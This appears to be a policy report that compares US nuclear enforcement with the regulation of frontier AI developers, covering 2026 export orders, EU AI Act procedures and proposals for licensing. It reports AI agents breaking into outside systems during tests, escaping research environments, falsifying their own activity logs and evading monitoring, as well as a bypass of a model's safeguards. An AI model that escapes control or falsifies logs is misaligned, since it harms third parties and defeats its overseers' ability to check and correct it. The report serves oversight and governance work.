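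A case at the Hatch plant in Georgia shows what a licensee may face without mediation. A senior radiation protection technician there had falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys. In August 2024 the NRC issued the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, a level III notice of violation without a fine. The notice put a formal violation on Southern Nuclear's record, which Constellation avoided, but it required none of the outside assessments or yearly training that Constellation accepted. Many companies would probably prefer the notice.

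Mediation may skew this comparison by attracting the cases in which a fine was most likely, which would leave fewer fines among the rest. But only one of the seven reactor cases in 2025 ended in a mediated order, so this effect cannot explain much of the pattern.

The lack of a citation in the Quad Cities order is a bigger concern than the lack of a fine. A licensee's recent violations can affect whether it is fined the next time, and the order does not specify whether the six apparent violations will count. The NRC could have settled this by adding one sentence. Because it did not, Constellation might later argue that it has a clean record, even though the NRC suspected three willful violations.

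### Evidence on whether the orders work

The NRC checks whether licensees do what they promised, which is easier to establish than whether the promises improved safety. Its 2024 report counts settlements and how many days cases took to process. A useful study would compare how often licensees broke rules after settling with how often others did after receiving notices for similar violations. Even a careful study might not find a clear difference, because there are so few mediated orders a year and most don't involve operating reactors.

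None of the seven reactor cases on the NRC's 2025 list involved a licensee breaking an earlier order. This is weak evidence, since it covers one year and one kind of licensee.

Inspections at Quad Cities show more clearly what the order has to fix. In the spring of 2025, before the mediation, plant operators found that vacuum breakers, which protect the containment structure during an accident, would not work because someone had left valves closed after a test. The NRC opened a special inspection (NRC, 2025).

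On May 19, a battery failed while workers were swapping its chargers, and Unit 1 shut down automatically. Two electrical buses, which distribute power to safety equipment, switched to a backup source of control power that did not meet safety standards. Operators did not notice for about 30 hours on one bus and 55 on the other. The procedure for the first bus included a step to switch back, which operators did not carry out, and the procedure for the second lacked that step.

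While the buses were on the wrong source, two emergency diesel generators and some emergency cooling pumps did not meet the license's conditions. Unit 2 should have shut down within a set time but did not. Constellation's report to the NRC left out several license conditions that had applied. The NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* (2026) treated the procedure failure and the incomplete report as low-level, non-cited violations, and inspectors found no willfulness in the reporting.

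The vacuum breaker problem and the battery failure support the order's wide scope. Closed valves, missed procedure steps and incomplete records had turned up at the same plant on different occasions, so retraining only the crew from March 2023 would have been too narrow. Both incidents came before the order, so they are not evidence that it failed, but they do provide a baseline, because such mistakes should become less common if the order works.

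In May 2026, the NRC reported that Quad Cities had operated safely in 2025, with only findings of very low safety significance, and remained under normal oversight (NRC, 2026). This is reassuring about the reactors but is little evidence of whether the order worked. The NRC gave the 2023 drain-down the same low rating, so a plant could receive only that rating every year while its staff still kept inaccurate logs.

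### What changed in 2026

The Enforcement Policy that took effect in February 2026 kept mediation and added no limits on what a settlement may contain. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained*, it put into writing the NRC's longstanding expectation that a mediated settlement should bring more comprehensive corrective actions than the traditional process might. Staff can now point to the policy when they ask a licensee for more than compliance. The revision also clarified that the NRC bases fines on the amounts in force when it assesses the penalty, rather than when the violation happened. In a case that takes two years to investigate, inflation adjustments could raise the fine slightly and make a settlement a little more attractive.

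The cuts to inspection may matter more, because the NRC can't negotiate over a violation that it doesn't know about. In March 2026, the agency announced changes to the Reactor Oversight Process that would reduce the hours spent on baseline inspections, the routine inspections every plant receives, by an estimated 38 percent (NRC 2026). It attributed the changes to the industry's sustained performance, new technology, the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300, which required it to revise the process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

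Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* describes the main changes:

- **Corrective action programs.** Two inspectors will visit every three years, instead of four every two years.
- **Engineering.** Staff had proposed a combined yearly inspection. The Commission approved it only once every three years, with a review of the new program after 24 months.
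- **Radiation protection.** The number of inspection procedures falls from seven to four, and inspectors will be able to carry out one of the four remotely.
- **Security.** Inspection resources fall by about half.
- **Minor problems.** Inspectors will use stricter criteria for what to record, so they will document fewer findings of very low significance.

The first of these changes is the most relevant to orders like the one for Quad Cities, which requires Constellation to enter the results of its safety culture assessment, and its plans for acting on them, into its corrective action program. If each team inspection of these programs lasts as long as before, the NRC will spend about a third as much inspector time on them. Inspections under the old procedure had produced more findings than those under any other. The staff had wanted to drop the team inspection and move its work into smaller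 yearly checks, but the Commission kept the inspection because it considered corrective action programs important to every area of safety.

The NRC has reasonable grounds to think it can inspect less. By 2024 it had gone 12 years without issuing a red finding, and it will keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The cuts apply to routine inspections, so the agency can still send people to check whether a licensee has complied with an order.

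But a good safety record partly results from past inspections, and willful violations are a particular problem because the people responsible may hide them. The Quad Cities drain-down would have looked minor if judged only by the risk to the reactor. If inspectors follow up fewer minor events, they may miss some in which an operator has falsified a log.

Earlier in 2026, the Commission also reduced the consequences of white findings. If a licensee finds the problem itself, a white finding no longer counts toward a move to closer oversight, though the NRC still follows it up. Several white findings no longer move a plant from Column 2 of the Action Matrix to Column 3. The first change rewards companies for reporting their own problems, which is useful to an agency with fewer inspectors. The second change is harder to defend for that reason, because it applies even when the NRC finds the problems.

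The Commission has told staff to bring forward any further Enforcement Policy changes that follow from Executive Order 14300 or the ADVANCE Act. Staff may decide future changes to the Reactor Oversight Process themselves, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a particular change is a policy matter. Staff will inform the commissioners of these changes through papers or notes to their assistants, which the NRC does not always make public.

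## What regulators can require of frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

When the NRC acts against a reactor operator, the company already holds a license that the agency can tighten. No frontier AI developer needs a license to train or release a model in the United States or the European Union, so neither government has one to tighten. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would change this, but none had become law by the November 2026 midterm elections.

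Governments have still found other ways to make developers change what they do. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against two Anthropic models, and in August the European Commission gained the power to make a developer's promises binding. Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their own work that summer after their AI agents (systems that act on a computer with little supervision) got into other organizations' systems.

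### Licensing proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended to US senators that an agency be set up to license the most capable AI systems, with the power to revoke licenses. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to keep the government informed, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licenses.

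Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal released a short framework in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models if they maintained programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. A company that dropped one of these programs could presumably lose its license, but the framework had no procedure for adding conditions to a license after a violation. In 2025 the senators introduced a narrower bill, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

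Four more federal proposals followed in 2026. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) describes the first in the table, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) covers the other three.

| Proposal | Status in the fall of 2026 | Main power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | In committee | Require authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and withdraw it; order a system disconnected, modified or disabled |
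| FRONTIER Act (Trahan and Obernolte) | Introduced in the House | Halt the deployment of dangerous models |
| Senate draft (Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz) | Under negotiation | Demand proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm; block unsafe models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating among lawmakers | Ask a federal judge to suspend a model |

Only the first of these would create anything like a reactor license. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would set up a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. But it would also permanently ban AI systems far more capable than humans, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. It would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence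 Ban*). A lawmaker who wanted licensing without a ban would therefore have trouble supporting the bill.

The Senate draft would rely on a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Krishnan's *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (2026) described a separate framework that Senator Maria Cantwell released in October, with enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing.

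Under Anthropic's draft law, only a judge could suspend a model, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

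According to reports, the FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would each let the government stop a dangerous model, but not impose lasting duties on a company that had broken a rule. A regulator that can ban a model could still bargain for changes by offering to lift the ban, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### The case against licensing models

One objection to licensing is that it favors large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. Altman's request for a licensing agency raised that suspicion, and so does a draft bill written by a company it would regulate.

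A more technical objection concerns who would need a license. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models. They criticize the usual practice of deciding which models to cover by counting the computing operations used in training.

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety plans rather than licenses for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Lawmakers later added a minimum training cost of $100 million, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it spent more computing power working through each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and math but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

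Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data or to redo part of a crashed run. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a more efficient successor that a covered model helped design. Companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would spend time checking whether they had. As computing got cheaper, a fixed threshold would also cover a growing number of ordinary models, stretching an agency that already had few experts.

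Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead set the threshold by something like a company's annual spending on AI research. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems. Rules for those firms could cover matters that do not depend on any one model, such as how a company protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders. But a spending threshold could miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply from other people's work.

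This is a good argument against licensing individual models, but it does not rule out licensing companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be. The incidents of 2026 also support their focus on companies, because the agents got out during testing and training, partly through badly secured test environments, and a license required only for release would have come too late.

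Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise a harder problem for anyone drafting a license. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. A reactor license can specify a maximum coolant pressure, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should first help the government understand the risks. That seems right, though a company license could begin with duties that are easier to check, such as reporting incidents and keeping test systems off the internet.

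### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a license to let foreigners use two of its models. On June 9, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

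On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

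An NRC order must state its grounds, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the department's order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote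 access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted the restrictions within weeks, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 he let selected organizations use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the remaining restrictions on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments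 or circumstances changed.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It promised the government early access to important new models, rapid reports of serious ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

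It is hard to judge whether the order was justified, because Anthropic and the administration each had an interest in their own version of events. Anthropic reported that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

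The order did get changes quickly, though. Within three weeks the government had a new safeguard and a set of promises that went beyond the original problem. It got them because Anthropic could not sell its best models in the meantime. But Lutnick imposed the restrictions, decided when Anthropic had done enough, and kept the power to impose them again. Anthropic never received a license with written terms, because Lutnick withdrew the requirement to have one.

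The government also influenced a model launch without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

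The European Union's AI Act has a more regular procedure. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models and adds duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission enforces these rules, mostly through its AI Office. The Commission's power to demand changes under Article 93 began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

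A case about a systemic risk could go through these steps:

1. **Information.** The Commission asks the provider for documents. Under European Commission's *Article 91*, it must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office tests the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
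3. **Dialogue.** Before requesting any changes, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
4. **Commitments.** During the dialogue, the provider may offer measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.
5. **Request.** If the dialogue does not settle the matter, the Commission can request measures itself.
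6. **Fine.** A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fourth step closely resembles a confirmatory order. The Commission does not have to prove a violation first, and the provider also benefits because the decision closes the case.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider, under different conditions. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, for which the article requires only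 that the request be necessary and appropriate. As worded, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for risk-reduction measures but not before it asks for a recall. The Commission would probably still evaluate the model before asking for a recall, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate.

Providers normally get at least 10 working days to comment before a measure takes effect, under the EU market surveillance rules that the Act applies to them. Procedural rules from 2026, published on EUR-Lex, confirm that the Commission can request measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. Once it opens proceedings, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply before imposing a fine.

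Binding commitments have two possible weaknesses. First, the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a *requested* measure, but a provider offers commitments before the Commission has requested anything. A provider that broke a commitment might argue that this ground did not apply, and the Commission would then have to show that the provider had infringed another part of the Act. Second, Article 93 has no procedure for changing or ending the commitments, or for reopening the case if they turn out to be inadequate. The Commission could address both problems by writing review dates and consequences into its decision, but the power is too new for there to be much record of how the Commission will use it.

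Article 93 also works best on models that are already for sale. A recall would take a model off the EU market but would not stop a company in California from training it further or using it internally.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change. A developer could therefore pay a penalty for violating its framework and then weaken the provision it violated.

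New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach, with a new office in the state's financial regulator and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois will add audits from 2028, which should make it easier to check whether developers keep their promises. None of the three laws appears to let an agency impose new duties on a particular developer after a violation. Both the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft bill would override at least some state laws of this kind.

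### The pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release.

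OpenAI announced the training pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had written new requirements for isolating its test systems, blocking internet access and monitoring what the models did. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

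The post attributed the changes to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. But OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). No regulator had determined which problem the company was correcting. The White House knew of the plan to delay Astra because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

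OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, having decided that it met the new requirements. It disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026), along with some of its evidence. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. Before the restart, it had not published a measurable standard for resuming the run.

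Within weeks, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23, so outsiders could not examine the fixes before training resumed. The September incident suggests that OpenAI had been too confident in its network controls in August, though it does not show that restarting the large run caused the problem.

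Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

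Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. The earliest case, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's position in mid-August was that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

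Two weeks later the contrast with OpenAI looked smaller. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the time of the post, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments remained out of use until they had a manual review or a better version of the new automatic monitor.

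Anthropic set these conditions and decided when it had met them. It asked outside testers to keep test systems off the internet, check them before each evaluation, give models explicit limits and monitor them in real time. It also planned an independent review by METR, but resumed most of the work without waiting for it.

Anthropic openly reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". These admissions are useful, but they are also a good reason for someone outside a company to check whether it is ready to resume.

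On September 29 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece that calls for licensing, points out that the accord is not binding. A company that ignored its auditor would not be violating an order, though it might embarrass itself and the president.

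## Which features could carry over to frontier AI licensing

If Congress created an agency to license frontier AI developers, the agency could copy some of the NRC's methods easily and others only after years of preparation. Writers have often compared nuclear and AI regulation, but they disagree about how the comparison is useful.

### Where the published comparisons disagree

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about weapons, treaties or the early years of atomic research. A newer group, on domestic safety regulation, treats the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as possible blueprints. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. Several writers in it want a single outside agency with a clear mandate, and some would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below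 a set level. In Hatz's summary, they discuss audits, liability and incident reports more than changing a license after a violation.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe. That is a reason to regulate AI carefully, but it doesn't show whether inspectors could check an AI company the way they check a reactor. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that a nuclear framework "inflates expectations" and distracts from practical rules for each sector. It mainly criticizes international control of AI, so its objection applies less to licensing within one country.

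Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, would apply nuclear safety engineering to the AI systems that people already use, because small failures can combine into large ones. But she opposes a general license for AI, since AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software and a license would reserve basic tools for a privileged few. A license that covered only the largest companies, which is compatible with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, would mostly avoid catching ordinary software but would not remove the concern about privilege.

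In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pushing governments to loosen nuclear safety rules and weaken nuclear regulators. They also object to using language models to draft licensing documents, because licensing is meant to make people reason about a plant and explain why it is safe. AI licensing would have the same weakness if a developer could submit fluent text that nobody at the company had thought through.

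### How a model differs from a reactor

An AI agency would have trouble finding an equivalent of the pressure limit in a reactor license. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers also lack a strong basis for predicting what a model will be able to do and reliable tests for models that can tell when they are being tested.

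RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* describes how governments had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology, and often disagreed about where it lay. Regulators could likewise agree on a rough limit for AI before scientists agree on the right one. But such a limit would be harder to defend at a hearing than one based on a pressure reading, which is another reason to start with duties that are easy to check.

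The NRC also has resident inspectors at every operating plant. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that an evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish cannot stop anything. An agency's own inspectors could, but the agency would have to keep enough of them, and the NRC is itself cutting inspections.

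Stopping a model is physically easier than stopping a reactor. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how chemical plant operators must follow a fixed sequence because an abrupt halt can itself cause a release. A stopped model needs no cooling, and a developer can usually resume training from a saved checkpoint. But it is difficult to know that everything has stopped, because an agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other systems. Halting training also doesn't stop a model already on sale from serving users.

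Models are easy to copy, too. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023 that someone could steal or leak them before release. Perez cites two US orders to delete AI models, against the photo app Everalbum in 2021 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2024. Both relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot readily confirm that no copy remains.

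Davis-Besse was still the same reactor after two years of shutdown, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, so an order naming one model could soon restrict nothing anyone used. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company that paused while its rivals continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. A pause would therefore give an AI agency great leverage, but a mistaken one could do the company lasting damage.

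### Written commitments with closing conditions

At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy made six promises in a letter, and the NRC closed them one at a time. This worked because the NRC had inspectors who could tell whether the company had finished the work, and the NRC could issue an order if it had not. An AI agency would need similar inspectors and the same power to issue orders. It would not need an agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, because the promises could concern network settings, records and staff. Written promises are therefore the easiest of the seven features to copy.

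Rosenbacke and colleagues want any AI company that claims to have its systems under control to name a responsible person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested. These would also be good requirements for a company's promises to a regulator. A promise to "improve containment" would not meet them. A promise that a named manager will show inspectors by June 1 that the test computers cannot reach the internet would come much closer to meeting them.

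The agency would also need records it could trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that high-risk organizations keep an auditable record of important activities and give inspectors selected parts on request. But during the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Developers would have to use a separate system, which the agents cannot change, to record what the agents do, and inspectors would have to know how to test that system.

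### Immediate effect on adequate evidence

The NRC can stop a plant at once because Congress gave it the power to issue orders and its rules give the licensee a quick way to challenge them. An AI agency would need a law that did both. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026 that Perez describes, would do part of this, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would require large developers to be able to cut off access to a model, suspend a particular use of it or shut it down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so after certain kinds of incident.

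A low standard of evidence suits AI because the developer holds most of the evidence and, as Perez points out, the AI system may corrupt that evidence. An agency that waited for proof could repeat the delay at Davis-Besse. But a wrongful pause could do a lot of damage, and section 2.202 sets no deadline for acting on a successful challenge. An AI law should set one, measured in days.

The regulator should also have evidence about the specific company it orders to stop. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the halt, Perez writes, because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew its order and issued a similar one. An AI agency that paused the whole industry after one company's accident could expect a similar lawsuit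 unless Congress had given it that specific power.

### Resumption only with the regulator's approval

Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments for governing AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop one, and none fully explains when operation may resume. The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a better model for restart conditions. The agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019, within days of the second crash, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the repairs each plane needed before flying. It set no return date in advance and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. Similarly, the NRC let Davis-Besse restart with a sound reactor head although nobody had fully established how the hole had formed.

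*ARC-2* (2026) proposes a staged return for suspended AI systems. At first, people confirm every consequential action before the system carries it out. The system then works under full human supervision for a set period, after which it must pass an audit of the cause and the repair to regain its authority. If the agency had revoked that authority altogether, the system would also need a new certification. *ARC-2* argues that operators have a reason to hide problems if they see no way to restore a system's authority. The stages apply to individual systems, but an agency could write them into an order against a developer.

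It would be harder for a regulator to tell whether an AI company had quietly resumed a training run than it is for the NRC to tell whether a reactor is running. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that a company might secretly use a model internally or release a different model from the one regulators approved. The regulator would need records from data centers, including rented ones, to compare with the developer's account.

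Approval decisions also depend on who makes them. Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner, replaced the chair and required White House review of all the NRC's draft rules. Guerra and Khlaaf write that governments use a supposed AI arms race to justify weakening nuclear regulators. That argument would put even more pressure on an agency that could hold back a leading AI company. Fixed terms for the agency's members would help only if the president could not remove them at will.

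### Consent in exchange for dropped penalties

An AI agency would struggle to meet a test like the backfit rule's, because nobody has settled what adequate protection from an AI model means. It would therefore rely on licensees' consent even more than the NRC does.

A bargain requires each side to have something to give up. At Quad Cities, the NRC gave up a possible fine and a citation, and Constellation gave up its right to a hearing. An AI agency would need the power to fine developers, hearings soon enough that a developer could realistically wait for one, and mediators who understood AI. Without such a hearing, a developer under a pause would accept almost any terms. Anthropic was in roughly that position in June 2026. Congress could reduce this pressure by letting a developer challenge a pause while negotiating the longer-term changes.

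The agency should also concede less than the NRC did at Quad Cities. It could waive the fine but keep an agreed statement of what happened, and specify that the violation would count against the company if it broke the rules again. The company's promises also need precise wording, because it may look for ways around them. Perez describes how a court ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the court found was meant to discourage users. An AI developer that promised to remove a tool from an agent could similarly give it another that did the same job.

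### Independent assessors for a fixed term

An AI agency could draw on groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which have already reviewed OpenAI's systems. But, like the NRC at Millstone, it would need its own experts to check the assessors' work. Under proposals in some of the works in Hatz's review, private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public oversight, while a public body would carry out the model evaluations that matter most for safety.

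The company under review should not pay its assessors directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a fund run by an independent body. They also cite NASA, which has separate staff, managers and budgets for checking software that astronauts' lives depend on. A fund would stop one developer from withholding an assessor's pay, but contributions would have to be compulsory, or developers could cut them together.

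The five-year term at Davis-Besse covered one reactor of a fixed design. An AI company might train many models in that time, with different methods and different staff. If the term lasted for a set number of months or a set number of new models, whichever took longer, the assessors would see more than one model.

Good assessments are no use if the agency ignores them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had been concerned about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed in 2023.

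### A public record of orders and closures

Anyone can read the order against Constellation and see what the company must do and by when. Publishing orders like this requires little except a legal duty to publish and a rule for withholding sensitive details, and an AI agency could have both from its first day. According to Perez, the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic remains unpublished.

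Some details would have to stay secret, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help another agent escape. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise for companies' records of their own decisions. The public would always learn that a record exists and see a summary, and anyone who withheld more would have to give a reason and a time limit.

Publication also helps other companies find the same fault. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found similar incidents. In 1987 the NRC sent every reactor licensee a notice about operators sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom. An AI agency could send its licensees a similar notice within days of an escape.

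### A published scale of violations and responses

The NRC's color ratings depend on estimates of how much a fault raises the chance of core damage, and AI has no equivalent figure. The NRC's older severity levels would transfer better because they do not need such an estimate.

California and New York have already defined one serious kind of event. Perez explains that both states' laws require a developer to report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. But a scale should grade the company's conduct as well as the model's, because a model may act deceptively without anyone at the company having broken a rule on purpose.

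A simple scale might look like this:

| Grade | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The developer finds and corrects a faulty network setting before any agent uses it | The developer records it |
| Moderate | An agent gets out, and the developer promptly stops it and reports it | Written commitments |
| Serious | An agent gets out after managers ignored a warning | Order, with an outside assessor |
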